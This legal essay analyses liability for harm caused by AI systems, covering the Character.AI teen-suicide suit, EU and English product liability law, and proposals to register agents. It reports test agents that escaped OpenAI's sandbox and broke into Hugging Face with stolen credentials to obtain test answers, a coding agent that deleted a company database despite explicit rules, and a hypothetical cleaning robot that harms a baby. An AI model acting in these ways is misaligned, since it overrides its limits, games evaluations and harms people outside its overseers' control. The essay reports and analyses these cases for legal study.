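Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, shortly after turning 14 in April 2023. His mental health declined severely, and he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had ties to the company. She alleged that the app's makers had designed it to manipulate users and that its chatbot had presented itself as a real person and a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

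Character Technologies argued that strict liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let the claim proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the lack of a way for users to block indecent content. In her view, the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the alleged defects.

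This distinction is hard to apply because any harm the design did to Setzer came through words. A claim that a chatbot said something cruel would probably fail under Conway's test, but lawyers can often reframe it as a claim that the app let a child into the conversation without checking his age, which could succeed.

Because Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. She also left open whether the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* quotes her as "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", although she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output.

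The claims against Google also survived. Garcia alleged that Google had helped develop the technology and, under one theory, that it had supplied a defective component. That theory could help someone suing a model developer whose model another business has built into an agent. But a component supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved, whereas a company that posts a model for anyone to download may never learn that a particular agent exists.

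No jury heard the evidence in Garcia's case because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms (Associated Press, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

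Lawyers have followed *Garcia* more visibly than judges have. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads strict liability for both defective design and failure to warn. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, two of them for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. These are allegations and do not show that another judge has accepted the theory. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* says decisions on the question are only starting to "trickle in". Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended any chance of an appeal that might have produced a binding ruling. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants "false hope".

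### The break-in at Hugging Face

Setzer was using a finished app roughly as its makers intended, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental and nobody had asked them to attack anyone. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that, by the state's figures, the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days.

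Hugging Face knew which company to sue, but a claimant in its position would have to connect the break-in to something a person at OpenAI did wrong. Criminal prosecutors would find this especially hard because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly access a computer without permission. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, says an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". A negligence claim avoids this problem because it doesn't require intent. The claimant could point to decisions OpenAI's staff made about the test, such as how securely to build the sandbox and how closely to watch it.

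Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared this to owning a tiger and failing to lock its cage. The law on tigers is stricter than that comparison suggests, because in most American states the keeper of a wild animal is liable for injuries its dangerous nature causes even if the keeper locked the cage properly. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Applying the wild animal rule to AI agents would answer that question, but no American court appears to have done so. Product liability, the more familiar strict rule, suits this incident poorly because OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market.

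*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that also compares AI systems to animals, based on how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, an AI system that prioritises emergency patients is a pit bull, and a dangerous system without an accountable owner is a wolf. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf problem. It seems closer to an escaped pit bull, since everyone knew whose agents they were. The invented travel agent is a better example of a wolf.

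### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old and very general bodies of law. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct, such as a factory polluting a river, that interferes with rights the public shares.

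Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered and misled the public. By his account, the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It had assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled. Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

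He argues that AI developers, "like any business", have a duty to work safely and within the law, and that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from the developers' experiments. He dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and sandbox. OpenAI had called the models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", so the parties will probably dispute foreseeability.

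Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a business deceived, which could make the total very large.

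None of this would compensate the owner of a computer hacked by an agent, who would still need a separate claim for damages. Restitution returns money that the defendant wrongly obtained, and the owner has usually paid OpenAI nothing. A nuisance order can be expensive. Former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case, but that money goes towards removing the hazard.

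OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The point about other labs is a weak defence on its own. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although most tugs did not carry radios. If every lab had identified the problem beforehand, the attack would also have been easier to foresee. But Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models only after OpenAI's announcement, so these disclosures are weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July.

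Four nonprofit groups brought a wider case the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. This lawsuit also seeks court orders rather than damages. No court has yet ruled on the merits of either case.

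### Why a defendant cannot simply blame the machine

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In 2024 the tribunal member ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

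*Moffatt* binds no other court, though most judges would have reached the same result without it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside a bolder American ruling, *Mobley v. Workday*. There, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. *Moffatt* holds a business responsible for the chatbot it deploys, and *Mobley* suggests that some claims can also reach the software's supplier.

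California's AB 316 follows a similar principle, barring defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. It still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer of the hypothetical agent's model could therefore still argue that the unknown launcher had retrained the model badly, or that nobody could have anticipated the injury.

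The foreseeability argument is very close to the one the statute forbids, because developers often call an agent autonomous precisely when it does something they did not expect. Courts will have to decide how much unpredictability a defendant can plead before the defense amounts to blaming the machine.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, has taken a position similar to the statute's. Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, records later showed that it had done what someone told it to do.

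That is factually doubtful. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that deleted the firm's main database in about nine seconds despite explicit safety rules. Ferguson's legal conclusion can still hold in that case, because people had given the agent a digital key that could delete the data. But his remarks are not law, and his record suggests that he would be more lenient toward general-purpose developers than they imply. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought a provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law.

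### A claim against the developer of the invented agent's model

The distinction in *Garcia* would be the first obstacle for the user who took the wrong dose. A claim that the model gave bad advice resembles the case about the mushroom book. The user would do better to challenge the design, arguing that the developer released a model that gives confident dosing instructions with no questions about other medicines and no advice to check with a pharmacist. If the agent software was supposed to make those checks, the user might have a stronger claim against that software's developer.

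The economic loss rule is a more serious problem for the 300 travellers. Under this rule, people generally cannot recover in tort for purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not follow from an injury or from damage to their property. Judges worry that liability would otherwise have no sensible limit, and they prefer to leave financial risks to contracts. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to local businesses that lost income when residents moved away from a huge gas leak, even though the gas company could have foreseen the loss.

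The travellers' lost bookings are a purely financial loss. A judge let bZx's users avoid the rule because they had a "special relationship" with the people who ran the service, but that exception applies to negligence claims, not strict product liability claims. The travellers would also struggle to show such a relationship with a model developer that had never heard of the agent. If they found the launcher, they could sue for breach of contract, but the rule would probably stop them recovering any of their $600,000 from the developer.

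The travellers might benefit indirectly if the injured user won. If the developer paid the user's full $400,000, the user would no longer need a share of the $80,000 wallet. The travellers could then divide all of it and receive about $267 each instead of $160, unless the developer claimed part of it to recover what it had paid on the launcher's behalf. The victims as a group would recover $480,000, or 48% of their losses, compared with 8% from the wallet alone.

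The developer would next argue that someone had changed the model. A manufacturer is generally liable only for defects that existed when the product left its control, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. The Berkman Klein researchers consider responsibility for such models diffuse once thousands of people have copied and altered them, but they would still hold a creator liable for extreme carelessness.

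The original model is usually still available to download, which gives a claimant an advantage that the buyer of a defective car may lack. An expert could ask the original and the agent's version the same medical question 1,000 times each. If the original recommended the dangerous dose 300 times and the retrained version 320 times, the original's developer would have a weak case for blaming the retraining. If the original never recommended it, the claim against its developer would probably fail. But the expert would also need a copy of the agent's version, which the host may have deleted when payment for the machine stopped.

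A developer may still be liable when someone else's retraining of its model contributed to the injury. Courts in many states hold a manufacturer liable if it could foresee the change to its product, and a company that releases a model for people to modify should expect them to do so. It is harder to determine whether the company could foresee the particular modification, and whether it had any practical way to make the model safe afterwards.

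A developer might also argue that it could not have foreseen an agent with no operator selling health advice alongside hotel rooms. Blycha and colleagues give the usual answer that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens, and they treat an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk. Wrong medical advice is a well-known danger of language models, and at least eight states have sued OpenAI over dangerous advice and other harms from ChatGPT, according to Boone. A model licence that forbade medical uses would be evidence that the developer had thought of the danger, although it might also count as a reasonable precaution.

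Foreseeability would matter more if the agent did something stranger, such as hacking a hospital's booking system to get a customer an earlier appointment and thereby causing a fatal delay for another patient. Before July 2026 a model developer could have argued with some force that this was unforeseeable, but that argument would be much weaker now.

### When nobody knows whose model it was

These claims depend on the injured user being able to identify the model. If the host has wiped the machine, the user may know only that the agent ran on some open-weight model. Agents can also switch models to save money, as Automaton does, so even an old record may not show which model produced the dangerous answer. A company that runs a model on its own servers usually has records of the requests it handled, but the developer of a downloaded model has none.

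The user could sue first and continue the search afterwards, though this helps only if the evidence still exists. California lets claimants name "Doe" defendants as placeholders for people or companies they cannot yet identify, and generally gives them three years to find and serve those defendants. Bonta named "Does 1-100" in the OpenAI case.

The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Sindell developed a tumour years later and blamed the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, many records had disappeared, and she could not show whose pills her mother had taken. By four votes to three, the court let her sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would be liable for a part of the damages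 that matched its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question:

$$D_i = s_i \times L$$

where L is the loss, s is company i's market share and D is what company i pays.

Under this approach, suppose the injured user who cannot collect $368,000 from the wallet sued three model developers with 50%, 30% and 10% of the market. The developers would owe $184,000, $110,400 and $36,800 respectively. The remaining $36,800 would go unpaid, because a later California ruling held that defendants do not have to cover the shares of companies missing from the case.

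The rule was reasonably fair to the drug companies because they had all made DES to the same formula. Over many cases, a company with a tenth of the sales would have caused about a tenth of the injuries. AI models differ far more. One may refuse to discuss doses while another makes them up, so dividing the loss by market share would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones and reduce the incentive to be careful. A California appeals court refused to extend *Sindell* to asbestos products partly because some were more dangerous than others.

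It is also unclear what the market would be. Downloads are a poor measure, since one person may download a model and never use it while another runs it on thousands of machines. A court would also have to decide whether a retrained copy counted towards the original developer's share. Market-share liability would work best if the candidate models had the same defect, for example because their developers had all trained them on the same faulty medical database.

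An older California case may be more useful when the records narrow the possible models to two. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Suppose the host's surviving records show that the agent used only two models that week, and both recommend the dangerous dose when an expert tests them. The injured user could ask a court to require each developer to prove that its model had not produced the answer. If neither could, either might owe much or all of the $368,000.

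## European and English law: the new Product Liability Directive and the 2026 statement on AI harms

American judges are still working out whether an AI system is a product. European legislators settled the question in October 2024 by adopting *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. The new Directive covers products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. Each member state must pass national laws to implement it, and on most points these laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the Directive.

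England has no equivalent statute, so people injured by an AI program there will mostly have to rely on negligence. In July 2026, a group of senior lawyers published their view of how judges are likely to treat such claims.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The Directive's recitals, which are its introductory explanatory notes, include AI systems by name and treat their developers as manufacturers.

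A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour does harm, so a developer cannot avoid liability just by showing that it did not expect what its agent did. It has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. This defence would be unlikely to succeed for a wrong dose, because experts have known for years that language models make such mistakes. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

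Information is not a product, and neither are services as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the 1985 law, held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The developer of the invented agent's model would cite that case. The injured user could answer that the newspaper printed a fixed text, whereas a program produced the agent's advice, and that the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". The user's argument looks stronger, but no court has yet decided the question.

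### The exception for free software

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. Posting code in a public repository does not normally count as commercial. Charging for the code does, and so does taking users' personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds a volunteer's code into something it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code.

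This works well when a company is at the end of the chain. In the invented example, the manufacturer is whoever put the free parts together, and nobody can find that person. A hobbyist who wrote the agent software would owe the injured user nothing under the Directive.

The developer of the open-weight model may not qualify for the open-source exemption, since a business can supply a product commercially without charging for it. If the developer gives the model away to attract customers to its paid services, a court could well treat the release as commercial. The model's licence might also be too restrictive, because the recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone may run, study, change and share. A university that released an identical model for research would probably be exempt.

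### The order of defendants

The Directive contains a list of possible defendants, designed so that a European consumer can usually sue someone in Europe:

| Possible defendant | When it is liable | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The product was defective | The unknown person who assembled the agent |
| Maker of a component | Its component was defective and made the whole product defective | The model developer, if it supplied the model commercially |
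| Importer | The manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU | Probably nobody, if people download the model directly from its developer |
| Authorised representative, which a manufacturer appoints in writing to act for it in the EU | The manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU | The model developer's representative, if it has one |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or sends goods for others | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Nobody |
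| Distributor | The claimant cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | Perhaps a website that distributes the model |
| Online marketplace | The same as for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think the product came from the marketplace or a trader under its control | Nobody, unless a marketplace had offered the agent as its own |

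An importer or representative is liable alongside the foreign manufacturer, and the claimant can recover the full loss from any one of them. A company that puts its own brand on a product counts as a manufacturer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), this means that a company selling AI agents built by others will be liable if an agent injures someone, even if the company was not at fault.

The list does not include the host, although the host may be the easiest business to find. A fulfilment provider has to offer at least two of four services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching), and renting out a computer is none of these. The host also does not supply the agent to customers, so a court would probably not treat it as a distributor.

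The user could have very few options if the model's developer is foreign. The EU's AI Act requires some foreign developers to appoint a representative, but it exempts most free open-source models. The user might then bring a claim against the operator of a model-sharing website, which could be liable if it cannot name anyone in the EU who answers for the model. The operator would reply that it only stores other people's files. If it does count as a distributor, it can still escape liability by naming its own supplier or a liable business in the EU, even if that business has no money.

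If the injured user does find a commercial model developer, that developer has a defence when the fault came from how the unknown launcher designed the agent. But if the model itself was defective, the Directive does not allow a court to reduce the developer's liability on the ground that someone else, such as a careless launcher, contributed to the harm, so the developer would owe the full $400,000.

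Liability is harder to assign when the model changes after its release. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer, but only a natural or legal person can be one, so an agent that rewrites its own code does not qualify. The Directive treats a developer that can still send updates as keeping control, and the developer remains liable for software defects that arise later. A developer that cannot send updates has a defence if it proves that the defect probably arose after release.

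### Victims who find nobody liable

Article 8(5) covers victims who get no compensation because none of the listed parties "can be held liable", or because the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states "may" compensate them through existing national schemes for particular sectors or set up new ones, preferably without public money.

The word "may" leaves the decision to governments, so a victim has no right to a scheme. A scheme only has to compensate people "appropriately", which could be less than their full loss. It covers people hurt by defective products, so they might still have to show that a product was defective, with no defendant to get evidence from.

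It is debatable whether the provision covers victims of a hidden launcher. On a strict reading it does not, because the launcher may be alive and solvent, and a court could hold them liable if anybody found them. The matching recital is worded more loosely. It refers to victims who go unpaid because no person "is held liable", which is exactly the situation of these victims. A government that wanted to help them could rely on the recital.

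A member state might not need Article 8(5) to set up a compensation scheme, because another recital leaves states free to run such schemes outside liability law. Some already do this for people harmed by medicines that were not defective. This freedom is important for people injured by a volunteer's free software, because the Directive, including Article 8(5), does not apply to that software.

### Losses the Directive covers

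Under the new rules, only human beings can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (except the defective product itself and property used only for work), and the loss of data not used for work. Compensation includes resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and neither contracts nor national law can cap it. The new rules also remove a €500 deduction that applied to property damage, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

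The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the 300 travellers have no claim under it against anyone on the list, even a rich European company that admits its model was defective. If the agent had instead wiped a traveller's family photographs, the traveller could recover the cost of restoring them. ActuIA makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the financial losses its AI agent causes.

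In the invented example, the Directive could cover at most $400,000 of the $1,000,000 total. It leaves contract and negligence claims to national law, so the travellers can still sue the launcher for breach of contract if they find out who that is.

### Proving a defect

The injured user must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes each easier to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit. Suppose the user has saved the agent's advice and has hospital records showing an overdose. If that evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the model on medical questions. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its records. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

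The court presumes that the model was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect.

When the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a separate presumption lets the user show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and say the user need not explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

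These rules help users harmed by an untraceable agent less than they help other users of AI. The duty to disclose falls on defendants, so national rules determine whether the user can get logs from a host that is not being sued. The presumptions also depend on the claimant knowing which product caused the harm. A user who cannot tell whose model the agent was running does not know whom to ask for test results.

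The user has three years to sue, and that period does not begin until the user knows, or should know, which business is liable. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A $50,000 wallet could keep a small agent running for nearly 49 years, so the agent could go on injuring people for almost four decades after claims against the original model's developer had expired.

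### National laws and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

Many governments have been slow to write the directive into national law. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, only the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland had taken steps towards a national law by late May 2025. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many member states were still making no progress and that the drafts others had published differed. Januschewsky, an Austrian software maker who has to comply with the rules, reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

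The delay could seriously weaken a victim's claim, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and a victim who still lost might be able to sue the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 as a companion law for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

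Fault-based claims can cover purely financial losses in some countries, so the proposal might have helped people like the travellers, though they would still have needed to find someone at fault. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system. Later that month, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

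### England and the household robot

The new Directive does not apply in England, although Northern Ireland must adopt it. English strict liability for products still rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the EU's 1985 directive.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, considers how AI might create "liability gaps", where nobody is liable for a harm. Its main example is a household robot that cleans and does small repairs without supervision. The makers followed every standard and designed it to recognise and avoid people, and it injured nobody in an enormous number of tests. It then injures a baby while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. It may have misidentified the baby as rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the baby could not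 make a mess.

The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen this. The Law Commission sees a difficulty with that defence, because negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, and a machine that moves around a home could obviously hurt a child. The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so were not careless. If a court agreed, nobody would be liable in negligence. The Law Commission does not assume that this would be wrong, since the law already leaves some accidents uncompensated.

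A robot is a slightly odd example because it is a physical product, so the baby's family could also sue under the 1987 Act, which does not require carelessness. A robot that injures a baby for no known reason would probably count as defective. The gap in liability is wider when the AI has no body. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the Act generally does not cover AI supplied purely as software or as a service. The Law Commission is reviewing that point.

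### The Taskforce's 2026 statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a government-backed panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its July 2026 statement concerns unintended harm. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptocurrency and smart contracts.

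The Taskforce starts from the position that AI has no legal personality. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system itself. An employer can still be liable for a worker who uses AI carelessly. Some organisations also have duties they cannot pass to anyone else. A hospital, for instance, is liable to a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic program even if it chose the program carefully. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* adds that the hospital could seek a contribution from the developer. If a clinic had told its patient to get dosing advice from the invented agent, the patient might be able to sue the clinic for breaching such a duty.

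Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons concludes that a developer's risk grows as its system does more without human input. But A&O Shearman reports another passage in which the Taskforce accepts that, unless courts develop the law further, they may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous agents.

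Both can be right, because they apply to different defendants. A company that builds an agent to act unsupervised has chosen that risk and should take more care over it, but the developer of a general-purpose model did not choose that risk if a stranger later turned the model into an agent. The Taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it could not foresee, and that any particular use is hard to foresee because so many are possible.

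The Taskforce also considers who is liable when someone misuses an AI system. English law rarely holds one person liable for another's wrongdoing, but it can if the defendant created a "source of danger" that the wrongdoer exploited. The Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that this would apply to a developer who released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could use it to do particular kinds of harm. It expects such cases to be rare, and rarer still for general-purpose systems. It compares the developers of those systems to knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will commit violent crimes.

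A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, since misuse of an AI model could do far more damage than a knife. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to continue against a company involved in selling a ship for scrap. The company allegedly knew that the ship would probably go to Bangladesh, where the shipbreaking yards were dangerous. The decision shows only that such a duty is arguable, but the case is a closer parallel than the knife because the danger was specific and the company could foresee where the ship would go.

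The Taskforce thinks developers who issue safety updates may take on more responsibility. It relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), where the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that open-source developers who actively maintained cryptocurrency software owed duties to an owner whose coins had allegedly been stolen. A&O Shearman notes that this gives developers a reason to withhold updates, but thinks the greater risk of injuring someone will usually outweigh it. Under the EU Directive, a developer remains responsible as long as it is able to send updates. In England, a developer that could send updates but never did might be safer from a lawsuit than one that tried to fix the problem.

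### The invented agent's users in England

The user who took the wrong dose would find it much harder to recover the $400,000 in England than in an EU country that had implemented the Directive. The 1987 Act probably does not help, because the model is pure software. A claim for negligent advice against the model's developer would also be weak, because the Taskforce does not think that a developer normally "makes" the statements that come out of a chatbot built on its model. It attributes them to the business that presents the chatbot as speaking for it, which here is the unknown launcher.

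A claim that the developer designed the model carelessly is more promising. Developers commonly test their models on medical questions before release, and one that had done so would struggle to argue that medical use was unforeseeable. The user would still have to establish a duty of care and show what a careful developer would have done differently. The "source of danger" argument would add little, since the launcher seems to have been careless rather than malicious. It would help more if the launcher had deliberately removed the model's medical safeguards and the developer knew that people were doing this.

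When evidence is missing, English judges can draw conclusions against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk. A user who knew that the agent had switched between two careless developers' models might ask for similar treatment. But *Fairchild* dealt with a limit of scientific knowledge, and a court may be less generous when the proof existed until a host deleted it.

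The 300 travellers have little to gain from any of this. English negligence law, like American law, seldom covers purely financial losses. It makes an exception where the defendant took responsibility towards the particular claimant, but a model developer that had never heard of the agent took no such responsibility for bookings made by the agent's customers.

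## Proposals to register agents and their operators

Most claims that the hypothetical agent's users could bring would be much stronger if they knew who had launched it. Under several recent proposals, a registry would record the launcher's name before the agent starts work, so that a victim could look up the name afterwards.

States already register companies. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a customer with a complaint against a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders, because the public record gives an address where the company accepts legal papers. An AI agent might soon hire workers, sign supply contracts and set prices. Even if the user who sent it out is liable for all this, a supplier who has dealt only with the agent cannot tell who that user is.

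### From identity check to revocation

Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies met in August 2026 to work on the problem. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the resulting design. An operator registers the agent with a third party, which doesn't have to be a government body, and the registry gives the agent a pseudonymous identifier. As with a number plate, a stranger can't learn anything about the owner from the identifier, but the registry can match it to a name. The identifiers are also "pairwise". In existing login systems, this means each website receives a different identifier, so websites can't combine their records about one person.

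Anyone could copy an identifier, so the agent also has to prove that it is entitled to use it. Pearson describes a method from Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs*, which proposes it for companies run by AI. The agent has two linked keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which the issuing authority puts in a signed certificate. For each act, the agent computes a signature s from the private key and the message m, and anyone can check the signature with the public key:

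$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, m,\, s) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

The message might be "one room in Lisbon, 3 May, $180", plus the time and a serial number so that nobody can submit it twice. If someone changed the price to $190, the signature would no longer be valid. A traveller who kept the message and signature could later prove that whoever held the agent's key had agreed to the booking.

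Businesses would choose how much to check. For a small sale, a shop might ignore the identifier or just confirm that it exists. Before a large transfer, a bank might ask for parts of the agent's registered profile, which would list its operator, its supplier, the AI models it uses and the limits of its authority. The list of models would help a user with a product liability claim, who might otherwise never learn whose model produced the agent's advice. An agent that switches models would have to update its entry.

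After an injury, the victim would ask for the operator's name. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could hold the most sensitive records and release them only through legal process. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an internet provider identifying a customer for a criminal investigation. A traveller owed $2,000 would need a cheap procedure, but a very easy one would also help anyone wanting to harass an operator.

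The registry could also revoke an agent's registration. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch", because an agent would lose its suppliers and customers if they were legally required to deal only with registered agents. Suppliers and customers would have to keep checking the registration, because a host that checked the certificate only when the account was opened would keep running the agent after its registration was revoked.

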